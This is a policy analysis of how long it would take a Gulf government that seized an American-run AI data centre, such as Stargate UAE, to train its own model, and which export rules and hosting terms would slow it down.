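A government that seized a cluster to train a model for itself would avoid Iran's worst problem, the lack of buyers and tankers. It would have more trouble finding skilled staff than Egypt did at Suez. Fewer people can keep a training run going on tens of thousands of chips than can guide a ship through a canal, and many who can run one have careers that depend on American companies. Their governments could also discourage them from going, as several governments did with oil technicians in 1951. Iran and Egypt both recruited abroad, and their different results suggest that a host should have replacements ready before it acts.

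### What a Gulf host would lose

For a host with AI ambitions, the most serious loss would be access to more chips. Washington could remove the country's companies and ministries from the approved list, and Nvidia could stop repairs and software updates. The host would then look to China, but in 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubted that Chinese suppliers could fill the gap soon. The first announced deployment of Huawei's AI chips abroad, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips. The main Chinese manufacturer was expected to make about 400,000 that year, most of them needed in China. Production may well have grown since, but the host would rely on a supplier with many other customers and, in 2025 at least, weaker chips.

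The UAE's investments in the United States would also be at risk. The Federal Register puts them at over $1 trillion, and the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion in all. The first figure probably includes money promised but not yet spent, so Washington could probably freeze much less. TNW values the whole Stargate UAE site at $30 billion. If Washington could freeze a tenth of the $1 trillion, the UAE would be risking more than three times the value of the finished site, and the first 200 MW is only a fifth of that site. The threat is credible because Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central-bank reserves in 2022. Both Gulf currencies are also pegged to the dollar, which would make a financial dispute with Washington unusually expensive.

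The UAE has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and EnterpriseAM notes that Microsoft and the private equity company Silver Lake, both shareholders in G42, have influence in Washington. These ties give the UAE some protection in a dispute over ownership terms or capacity. They would protect it much less after a seizure, because the American investors and laboratories that normally defend the UAE would be among the victims or would fear being next.

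American security support would be the hardest thing for a host state to replace. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and the July 2026 rule made it easier for the Emirati armed forces to buy American military equipment. Because of the war with Iran, the Gulf governments need American air defences and intelligence now. Washington needs its bases in the Gulf, so it might hesitate to withdraw entirely, but even a slower supply of interceptor missiles would frighten a government under attack.

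A seizure would also damage the host's business. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to other governments, promising that they keep legal and political control over the work they run on its machines. Few of them would believe that promise after the UAE took over a customer's cluster. Saudi Arabia would face the same distrust from the cloud companies it hopes to attract to Oxagon and Riyadh.

Together, these losses would far outweigh what a host could gain from a single cluster, as long as it can buy chips. Under the July rule, G42 can buy as many as Nvidia will sell it, and the UAE would lose the right to buy better chips if it stole those of an American company.

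The consequences of a smaller step are much less certain. If the UAE ordered OpenAI to lend it a tenth of the cluster for air defence work during an Iranian attack, the American government might object privately and do nothing else. It would be reluctant to abandon an ally in wartime over 20 MW. A host could later raise its share in steps, each too small to justify breaking off relations. An order to the operator therefore deserves more attention than an armed seizure.

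### When the price falls

A threat to cut off supplies deters a host only while the supplies continue. If Washington had already stopped chip deliveries, a host would lose no further deliveries by seizing the chips on its soil. Russia kept the leased aircraft after Western sanctions had begun, when returning them would not have restored its supply of spare parts. Just Security similarly says that the Gulf host states could freeze payments, turn to Chinese companies or try to seize the chips if they decided that the United States was not keeping its side of the bargain.

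Such a rupture could start if Washington let G42's approval lapse on 6 April 2027. G42 would again need licences, and a later administration might refuse them. According to Just Security, the whole July decision could be reversed if leadership in Washington changes. Even then, the UAE would risk its investments and air defences by seizing the clusters, and its ministries might still be able to buy chips. It would have far less to lose only if several of these ties broke at once, for instance if the United States left its Gulf bases and also cut off technology. The UAE would then also have the strongest motive to act, since captured chips might be the last good ones it could get.

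War could also reduce the consequences of a seizure for the host. After the attacks on Amazon's data centres, other American companies may decide that the risk to their staff is too great. If an operator evacuated a cluster, the host could say it was looking after abandoned equipment, and few people in Washington would want a confrontation over it. The host would still have to get into the machines.

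A government might also accept all the consequences of a takeover, including the loss of future chip deliveries and the freezing of its assets, if it believed that one model would be decisive. For example, it might expect the first system that could automate AI research to give its owner a permanent lead. Just Security mentions a milder version, in which AI becomes so strategically important that the Gulf states feel they must have more control over it.

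This reasoning requires the host to believe that it could build such a model first, with a captured cluster and a new team, while American companies carried on with their own clusters and staff. That is very hard to believe with 200 MW in 2026. It would be somewhat easier with a full gigawatt in 2028, or if the host had also obtained the weights of a leading American model. But the American government would probably hear the same forecasts and could act before the training run finished. It has troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, close to the site.

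## How long a breakout would take

A host state that accepted the consequences of a takeover would still have to train a model on the seized American chips. In the formula for breakout time, T = d + F / (N·r·u), outsiders can calculate the length of the training run, F / (N·r·u), fairly well, but estimating the delay, d, is mostly a matter of judgement. The delay covers several stages, and a well-prepared host could work on some of them at the same time.

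The main case here is a takeover of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE, with 100,000 GB300s, in which the operator refuses to help. Until that site is in service, a host could break out only with the much smaller clouds that Humain and G42 run themselves.

### The main training run

For a run measured in days, the formula is

days = total FLOP / (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400).

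Utilisation is the u of the earlier formula, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Nvidia rates a cabinet of 72 GB300s at 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip, in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. SuperX's *NVIDIA GB300*, a server company's product page, notes that the 16-bit rating is "sparse", meaning it assumes a shortcut in which the chip skips numbers that are zero. Large training runs don't normally use this shortcut, so the useful peak is half as high, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ per chip.

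At 35 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips do about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. The table shows how long a run would take on clusters of three sizes. The smallest matches the export allowance that G42 and Humain each received in 2025, and the largest is a year's supply under the UAE's reported quota.

| Model to match | Total FLOP | 35,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 days | 3 days | Half a day |
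| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 189 days | 66 days | 13 days |
| Scenario for 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 945 days | 331 days | 66 days |

Humain has ordered 6,000 B300s. If they are as fast as GB300s, they would take about six weeks to match the compute used to train GPT-4 and three years to match that used for Grok 4. The Grok 4 figure is an estimate by Epoch AI, which calls that training run the largest known.

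Epoch AI also estimates that the Grok 4 run took 246 million H100-hours. 100,000 GB300s do the work of about 253,000 H100s, so they would supply those hours in 41 days instead of 66. Together with Epoch AI's estimate of the run's total computation, this figure implies that xAI achieved about 57 per cent utilisation, which is high for 16-bit training. Perhaps xAI did some of the work in a faster 8-bit format, or perhaps one of the estimates is wrong. Epoch AI says that both rest largely on vague public statements by xAI.

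A host could also use 8-bit numbers, which would double the chips' peak speed and cut the run from 66 days to 33 at the same utilisation, but rounding errors would make the training harder to keep stable. The 66-day estimate assumes 35 per cent utilisation, and a new team on an unfamiliar cluster is more likely to fall below that than to exceed it. The same run would take 51 days at 45 per cent and 116 days at 20 per cent.

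### Stoppages, missing chips and scattered sites

Large training runs stop often. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one by Meta that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. At ten minutes each, the 466 interruptions would take up 6 per cent of the run, and at an hour each they would take up 36 per cent.

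Meta used about 16,000 chips. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about 53 times a day, or every 27 minutes. Losing ten minutes each time would stretch a 66-day run to about 104 days. If each recovery took an hour, the run would hardly advance, because the next failure would usually come before the engineers had recovered from the last. A host therefore needs software that finds a faulty machine, works around it and resumes the job within minutes. Spare parts matter much less, since few chips would fail permanently in 66 days.

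The run would be delayed more if the host never got some of the chips working. With only 60 per cent of the chips running, it would take 110 days instead of 66. If utilisation were also only 20 per cent, it would take 193 days.

Spreading the chips over several sites would slow a single run further, mainly because the chips would have to share the cables between sites; distance itself would matter little. In a large run, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, they have to average their corrections to the model's weights before any group can continue. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, the corrections come to 2 terabytes. Inside a GB300 cluster, every chip has its own connection of 800 gigabits a second, so the exchange is quick. Between two sites, a shared link of 10 terabits a second would take 1.6 seconds to carry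 2 terabytes, and a link of 1 terabit a second would take 16 seconds.

If each step takes ten seconds of computing, the faster link makes the run 16 per cent longer and the slower one makes it 2.6 times as long. Engineers can reduce the delay by sending some corrections while the chips are still computing others. They can also exchange corrections less often, but the copies of the model then diverge between exchanges and may learn less from the same amount of computing. Every site also has to wait for the slowest, so a fault at one delays the rest.

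For the UAE, the size of the loss depends on unbuilt links between sites. A run on the first 200 MW would be unaffected, because the dispersal plan leaves that phase where it is. The loss would occur if the UAE tried to combine several later sites for a larger run.

### What Gulf laboratories have trained

Gulf-trained models are the best available evidence on whether the two states have the people and software for a large training run. As a rule of thumb, the total FLOP used to train a model is about six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in its training text. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those.

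The strongest evidence comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that the institute trained from scratch on about 15 trillion tokens, a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The settings in the paper imply that the main run used about 3,200 Nvidia H200s. The engineers wrote their own software to detect hardware faults and restart the job, and they built an alarm for jumps in the model's error rate. When a severe jump came at around step 464,000 of 1.25 million, the system went back to an earlier saved copy, resumed the run and notified the team.

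Training K2-V2 took the skills a captured cluster would need, but on a much smaller scale. Grok 4 took about 80 times as much computing as K2-V2, and 100,000 GB300s could repeat the whole K2-V2 run in 20 hours. Engineers who have managed 3,200 chips would have to manage 31 times as many, with faults coming roughly 31 times as often.

The institute followed with K2 Horizon, a set of six models, in September 2026. The largest has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. *K2-Horizon* (2026) shows how much the institute relied on published Chinese designs. Three of the smaller models copy the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the two mixture-of-experts models follow a DeepSeek design, though the institute added three components of its own. *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM, says the largest model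 is meant to compete with the leading open-weight models, but the report relies on the university's own claims.

WAM also reports that the institute works from Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Hector Liu, who directs the Silicon Valley laboratory, is one of the two contacts named on the K2-V2 paper. In a confrontation, Washington could forbid the Californian staff to help, and the host might lose some of its most experienced people. The staff in Abu Dhabi would still have the code, data and methods, which the institute has published.

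Jais, also from Abu Dhabi, is weaker evidence. *Jais 2* is a joint project of MBZUAI, the Emirati company Inception and the American chip company Cerebras. *Jais 2* (2025) reports that they trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 2.2 trillion tokens. That is roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP of compute. They used Cerebras machines, which keep the whole model in one central memory and stream it to the processors, so, as Cerebras points out, the model does not have to be divided among hundreds of chips. Dividing the model would be one of the main difficulties on a captured Nvidia cluster.

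The Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, trained a 180-billion-parameter Falcon model in 2023 on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It has since also worked on small models. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model built on one of the institute's own models.

Cabral, in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, treats Jais and another MBZUAI model, K2 Think, as signs that the UAE can compete in AI. According to *K2-Think* (2025), the team built K2 Think by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to reason better. This is good evidence that the UAE can retrain an open-weight model, but it doesn't show that the country can train a large model from scratch.

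Saudi Arabia has less experience of training models from scratch. Its ALLaM models come from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, and Humain uses a 34-billion-parameter version for its chat service, according to Nacar (2025), in *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the authority built some ALLaM models on Meta's Llama 2. *ALLaM* (2024) lists versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, but marks only a 7-billion-parameter version as trained from scratch. Saudi Arabia has been better at collecting data, with more than 400 experts and 160 government organisations helping to build the Arabic dataset for ALLaM.

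HUMAIN (2026) announced that it had commissioned humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion parameters, from the Chinese company MiniMax. MiniMax made it by further training one of its existing models on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China's MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) presents the project as a sign of deepening AI ties between Saudi Arabia and China. A Saudi government that broke with its American partners might hire a Chinese company in the same way, and Washington would have less influence over that company than over engineers whose careers depend on American firms.

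| Model | Who trained it | Starting point | Parameters | Approximate training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | Technology Innovation Institute | Scratch | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| ALLaM, largest version (2024) | Saudi Data and AI Authority | Apparently Llama 2 | 70 billion | Not estimated |
| K2 Think (2025) | MBZUAI | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | Not estimated |
| Jais 2 (2025) | MBZUAI, Inception and Cerebras | Scratch | 70 billion | 9 × 10²³ |
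| K2-V2 (2025) | MBZUAI | Scratch | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon, largest model (2026) | MBZUAI | Scratch | 375 billion, 23 billion active | 2 × 10²⁴ if it saw 15 trillion tokens |
| humain-m3 (2026) | MiniMax for Humain | MiniMax-M3 | 428 billion | At most 2.6 × 10²⁴ for each trillion tokens added |

Every training run in the table used less than 1/70 of the compute used to train Grok 4. The UAE has several groups that can train a model from scratch, while Saudi Arabia seems to depend more on foreign models and contractors.

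### From takeover to finished model

The estimates in the next table assume a training run as large as Grok 4's on the 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi. All except the estimate for the training run itself are rough judgements, because nobody has taken over a cluster of this kind.

| Stage | Low | High | What it can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining command | 1 week | 6 months | Assembling staff |
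| Restoring service | 2 weeks | 4 months | Assembling staff |
| Assembling staff, data and software | 4 weeks | 12 months | Both stages above; the host can also start before the takeover |
| Main training run | 6 weeks | 6 months | Preparations for further training |
| Further training and testing | 4 weeks | 4 months | Partly with the main run |

The host might gain control of the clusters in a week if G42, which probably owns the chips, had kept its own administrator access, or if some of the operator's engineers cooperated. The high figure applies if the operator wiped the machines' settings and left with the credentials. The host's engineers would then have to find a way into each type of machine without Nvidia's help.

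Restoring service means getting the network, storage and scheduling software to work together again, then running test jobs to find faulty cables and chips. This could take as little as two weeks, but only if most of the operator's settings survive. It could take four months if people who didn't design the network have to rebuild its settings from scratch.

Preparing the staff, data and software in four weeks would require an existing team, such as the one behind K2, to move to the cluster with its own code. Recruiting a team abroad against American opposition could take a year. A run of this size would also need more data: the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter suggests training a model with about 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as in K2-V2's main run. The K2 team stretched its data by repeating good documents and generating artificial text,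 and a larger run would need much more of both.

The host would also have to decide how many experiments to do before the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs. A host could save time by following published recipes. If it used as much computing on trials as on the final run, it would need the whole cluster for another 66 days, although it could do some trials on its own chips before the takeover.

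The low figure for the main run comes from Epoch AI's count of H100-hours, and the high figure comes from the case with 60 per cent of the chips and 20 per cent utilisation. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use software tools. Much of this work is generating answers and rewarding the good ones, so scattered sites can do it fairly well. A government that wanted the model only for experiments might stop after four weeks, but one that planned to rely on it for military planning would want to test it for longer.

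In the low case, the team is ready after four weeks, when the cluster is already working, and the model is finished ten weeks later, for a total of 14 weeks, or a little over three months. In the high case, finding staff takes longest, and the total is about 22 months. A middle case might include two months to gain command, six weeks to restore service, three and a half months for a training run with many stoppages, and two months of further training. The total would be nine months, close to the one-year breakout time that American negotiators wanted for Iran, but with a much wider margin of error. A failed first run could add months to any of these totals.

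Overlapping the last two stages would save a few weeks at most. An operator that obeyed the host's orders could hand over a working cluster within days, but the main run and the further training would still take about ten weeks. Its cooperation would help much more in the middle and high cases, because its engineers could keep the cluster running well. A host could shorten the period after a takeover by preparing its team, data and code beforehand on chips it already runs. Its partners would find it hard to object, because this preparation looks the same as an ordinary national AI programme.

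### Chasing a moving frontier

Matching Grok 4 would not have given a host a frontier model in late 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. No estimate has been published for the leading closed models of 2026, so any figure for them is a scenario. If the fivefold trend held, Grok 4's counterpart a year later would need 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 100,000 GB300s 331 days. It would take 265 days at fourfold growth and 397 days at sixfold growth.

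The frontier would also go on moving during those 331 days. A host that wanted to come as close to it as possible would have to choose how long to train. If it stopped early, it would waste the cluster, but if it continued for too long, rivals' runs would grow faster than its own. For a run lasting L years that starts t years after Grok 4, the host's share of the frontier run's computing at the finish is

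share = C·L / (F·5^(t + L)),

where C is the cluster's FLOP per year and F is the FLOP of the Grok 4 run. The share is highest when L = 1 / ln 5, or about 0.62 years, whatever the size of the cluster. Suppose that the host starts at the beginning of 2027, about a year and a half after Grok 4's release, with 100,000 GB300s. After the best possible run, of about 227 days, it would have used 11 per cent of the computing in a frontier run at that time. The share would be 18 per cent with fourfold growth and 8 per cent with sixfold.

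The full gigawatt would not help much. Epoch AI expects it in early 2028, with about eight times the computing power of the first 200 MW. If frontier training continues on the fivefold trend until then, the best run would reach only about 18 per cent of the frontier, even with no delay in taking control.

These shares may understate how capable a host's model would be, because ability depends on more than computing power and a newcomer can use methods that others have already discovered. A new flagship model also doesn't always need a larger final training run than the last. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, but it expects the next flagship to use more. The fivefold trend might also slow as runs become more expensive. A host that used a tenth of the frontier's compute would probably produce a model well behind the best,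 but less far behind than the tenfold difference in compute suggests.

The host would have many competitors at 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 3, released in February 2025, is the first model in Epoch AI's records above that level, and Epoch projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A cluster of 100,000 GB300s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days. The leading companies also have far more chips than the host would capture. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, seven times as many as the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would provide, and xAI was using about 615,000. These companies don't use all their chips for training, but they can run large experiments and serve customers at the same time, while the host would have to choose between the two.

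### What a breakout would add to open-weight models

A host with a lower target could reach it much sooner. The table uses the same hostile takeover scenario and adds the time needed to gain control, restore service and test the result.

| Threshold | Main training on 100,000 chips | Total time after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Running an open-weight model at scale | None | 10 days to 7 months |
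| Retraining an open-weight model | Hours to weeks | 2 to 15 months |
| Training a model of Grok 4's size from scratch | 66 days | 3 to 22 months |

Running an open-weight model requires the least, because each cabinet can work alone. A model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes, and a GB300 cabinet has 20 terabytes of fast memory. The host could start with the first cabinet it unlocked and add others one by one. The GB300 also suits this work better than training. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* explains that the GB300 improves on its predecessor, the GB200, in memory and 4-bit arithmetic, which are most useful for running finished models. Its speed in the 16-bit format common in training is unchanged.

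But a Gulf state can reach this threshold on its own chips, so taking over an American-run cluster would only add capacity. Humain plans to serve a 3-trillion-parameter open-weight model from infrastructure it runs in Saudi Arabia by 15 December 2026 (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*).

Retraining doesn't need a captured cluster either. Even if humain-m3 used all its parameters for every token, a trillion tokens of extra training would take Humain's 6,000 B300s about six days. The host could also train a respectable open model from scratch. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Chinese model, unrelated to Abu Dhabi's K2, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a week on the same 6,000 chips. The real project would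 take longer because this calculation leaves out failed attempts and further training, but a lack of skill would constrain the host before a lack of chips did.

That leaves the frontier training run as the main thing a host could do only with a captured cluster, and its value depends on what the host could download instead. Epoch AI found in 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that lag holds, the host could download a match for today's best closed model for free in about four months. Training one from scratch would take nine months on the middle estimate, and even on the low estimate the host would finish only a few weeks before the open-weight model appeared. With the same lag, open-weight models had probably caught up with Grok 4 by the end of 2025. A host that trained a model of Grok 4's size with the methods of that time would end up with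 a worse model than it could have downloaded on the day of the takeover.

The host could use the chips sooner by giving the best available open-weight model a very large amount of further training. This would skip the main training run and could take two or three months if the takeover went well. If OpenAI was right to concentrate on further training for GPT-5, the result might be better than any open model, at least in fields where software can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. The work would require skills that were used on a small scale to build K2 Think. Any lead would last months at most, because open-weight developers are doing the same work.

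A host might want to train its own model from scratch even if the result were somewhat worse than the best foreign one. Gulf laboratories already build on open models from Alibaba, MiniMax and Meta, and any of these companies could keep its next model closed. If the supply of open models stopped, a host would have only those already published, which would fall further behind each month. It might also distrust a foreign model for military work, since developers can hide behaviour in the weights that is very hard to find. In addition, a four-month gap on tests may understate the difference in practical work.

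None of them is a reason to hurry, though, and a host with time can train on its own chips. The most likely reason for a sudden takeover is the need to run many copies of an existing model at once, for instance to analyse intelligence or search for software flaws during a war. Breakout for that purpose could take as little as ten days.

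## Hosting terms that would lengthen breakout time

American export rules, laws and contracts could slow a host at several of these stages. But most of the rules in force at the end of 2026 aim to keep the chips away from China, and a rule can do that without slowing a host that wants the chips for itself.

### Rules aimed at China

The newest rule, issued by the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using chips remotely in third countries. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced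 AI Chips*, 2026).

Suppliers now need a licence for chips they know are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Russia and Iran among the embargoed countries, but not the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). That is roughly 300 GB300s, or four cabinets.

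The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and whoever holds the hardware needs a licence. WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres run by American companies, so OpenAI and Oracle would have to comply in Abu Dhabi. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

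An Emirati or Saudi government that trained its own model with its own staff would not break this rule, which would affect it only if it wanted Chinese help. Humain's 6,000 B300s could do the extra training behind humain-m3 in about six days. Without a licence, MiniMax's engineers would have to stay under the threshold if they did this work on Humain's chips, and on 300 chips it would take about four months. The rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so it seems not to cover Chinese engineers who take jobs at an Emirati company.

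The rule matters while the host is still preparing on its own chips and wants to keep buying more. If the host was counting on a Chinese contractor, the rule could delay it in assembling a team by some months. A host that had already seized an American cluster would have no reason to obey it.

The rule may not survive in its present form. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the agency explicit power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale therefore thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

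### Where the two countries stand in the regulations

Law firms disagree about how the November rule affects the UAE. Most say that it adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the UAE, with an exception for preapproved recipients. They probably differ over what counts as a new requirement. In July, BIS had already kept a licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE, except for recipients on its approved list. That requirement rested on a worldwide one, which the November rule replaced with narrower ones, so the rule would have had to restate the UAE's. If so, little has changed for G42, Emirati ministries or the eight approved American companies.

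Saudi Arabia has no such list. BIS requires a licence to export advanced chips to several country groups, including D:4, which covers countries that raise missile-proliferation concerns. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) put both Saudi Arabia and the UAE in D:4. The UAE left it in July 2026. Saudi Arabia still seems to be in it, since Humain needed authorisation for its chips in November 2025 and no change to the kingdom's status has been announced since. Washington can therefore attach conditions to each Saudi shipment, which it has largely stopped doing for the UAE.

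### What binds the hosts now

The November 2025 approvals came with security and reporting conditions for G42 and Humain. American law keeps export licences confidential, so outsiders don't know exactly what the two companies promised. Conditions of this kind usually cover who may enter the building, who the customers are and whether the chips are still there. They would help Washington notice a national training run sooner. Nothing public suggests that they limit what either company may train or make the machines harder to use.

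For the UAE, even these conditions apply mainly to chips delivered before July 2026. For later deliveries, the remaining control is over who receives the chips. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) argues that press reports exaggerated the July rule, which widened exceptions for approved recipients but left the licensing system in place. The rule's text in the Federal Register excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors from the approval it gives ministries. Mohamed bin Zayed University, whose institute trained the K2 models, is not on the list of approved recipients by name. But its engineers could use chips that G42 holds, because the November rule restricts remote access only for companies from embargoed countries and Macau, so the list limits who may own the chips without lengthening breakout time.

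BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works to catch goods passing through to prohibited buyers. In November 2026, the UAE was among nine US partners that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). Both measures mainly address leaks to third countries.

The agreement between Microsoft and G42 goes further on enforcement. Microsoft told Reuters in 2024 that it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it would not have to rely on Emirati courts and could pursue G42's assets in other countries. The two companies signed what they called an intergovernmental assurance agreement, after consulting both governments, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The full text is not public, but G42 promised to follow security standards and check who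 its customers were.

Foreign arbitration is an advantage where, as Egan observed, the government can override legislation overnight. But arbitration takes many months, often more than the nine in the middle estimate for a breakout, and it ends in an order to pay damages. The agreement also binds G42 only as a company. If the Emirati government ordered G42 to break it, Microsoft would have a claim for money but no faster way to get the machines back. The agreement covers Microsoft's dealings with G42, and there is no public sign that it extends to the cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are due to run.

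### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to adding a requirement for the chips themselves. In early December 2026, Bloomberg's Eastland reported that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The final text was not yet public.

Unless negotiators changed this at the last moment, the Chip Security Act requires some way of checking whether chips have moved, and signals from the chips are only one way to do it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the definition of a "chip security mechanism" in the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition includes periodic audits at the approved site. The Commerce Department would choose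 among them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) likewise describes a choice between inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips, and Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* instead says that the act mandates location verification, following a press release by a congressional committee that supports it.

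The technology is probably not the obstacle. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates potentially infeasible. But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but put nothing in writing. Nvidia has since announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) must use its Fleet Intelligence software outside the United States. The software can show American auditors where the processors are. Humain and Core42 appear to be neoclouds, but it is unclear whether Nvidia will treat them that way.

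Audits, inventories and location checks would not delay a seizure, because they only catch chips that have left their approved site. The location-check software might stop reporting when the host cut the outside network, but by then the operator would already have lost its own computing jobs and called Washington.

The act's requirement would also cover only chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect, and the March text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose it. If the law passes in December 2026 and the department takes the full year, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could be full of chips that arrived before the requirement applied.

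The act could still help. Regular audits would put American inspectors inside host-run clusters, where they might notice preparations for a national project. Also, once chips carry firmware that reports to a remote server, a later law could more easily require firmware that needs a renewed licence to keep working.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds data governed by another country's law. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg after the two signed a treaty in 2017. Estonia wanted copies of its state registers somewhere safe from an attack on its territory, and Luxembourg promised not to enter the premises without permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would offer similar terms on a larger scale, allowing foreign governments, or companies working under agreements with them, to run data centres in the kingdom under foreign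 law.

A data embassy would remove one of the host's less conspicuous options, ordering the operator to hand over capacity, because the host would have given up the right to issue that order. The operator could lawfully refuse, and if the treaty gave its staff immunity, the police could not lawfully arrest them. To force the operator to comply, the host would have to openly break a treaty with the United States, which a government hoping to borrow a tenth of a cluster quietly would want to avoid.

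The treaty would do very little to restrain a host that had decided to seize the cluster. Such a host would already have accepted a breach with Washington, and the treaty adds no physical or technical barrier to taking the machines. Iran's revolutionaries seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, even though the inviolability of embassies is one of the oldest rules of international law. The International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages, but they were held for 444 days in all.

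Data embassies also protect data better than they protect chips. Encryption already protects the data if the operator keeps the keys abroad. But the host would want the chips, which under the usual arrangement might belong to a company it controls. A treaty could declare the equipment as inviolable as the data, though that would still add no time to a takeover.

### How much time each proposal would add

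Other proposals would change who owns the chips, how the site is built or what happens after a breach. The table applies them to a hostile takeover of the first 200 MW followed by a training run the size of Grok 4's, except where a row lists another route. Without any such terms, the estimates were 14 weeks in the quickest case and nine months in the middle case. The table's figures depend on the same rough judgements.

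| Term | Stage affected | Time added |
|---|---|---|
| American ownership of the chips | Gaining command | About a month in the quickest case, little in the middle case |
| Access for the operator alone, with keys and settings kept abroad | Gaining command and restoring service | Up to nine months in the quickest case, six or seven in the middle case |
| A 20 per cent cap on the host's share | Main run, if the host uses only its own share | Almost nine months; nothing after a seizure |
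| Slow links, suitable only for inference | Main run | Six months or more, unless the host rebuilds the network |
| Delivery in four equal stages | Main run | Six and a half months if the host acts after the first stage, nothing after the last |
| On-site inspection | None | None, but earlier warning |
| Automatic cut-off of supply | Repairs | Very little |

**American ownership.** American ownership would lengthen breakout time mainly by limiting the host's access. In the quickest case, the host gained command within a week because G42, as the owner, had kept its own administrator accounts. Suppose an American owner had kept G42 out and gaining command took six weeks. Restoring service would take another two, so training could start after eight weeks. In the original case it started after four, when the team was ready, so the total would rise from 14 weeks to 18. Where the host has no such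 access anyway, American ownership would add almost nothing.

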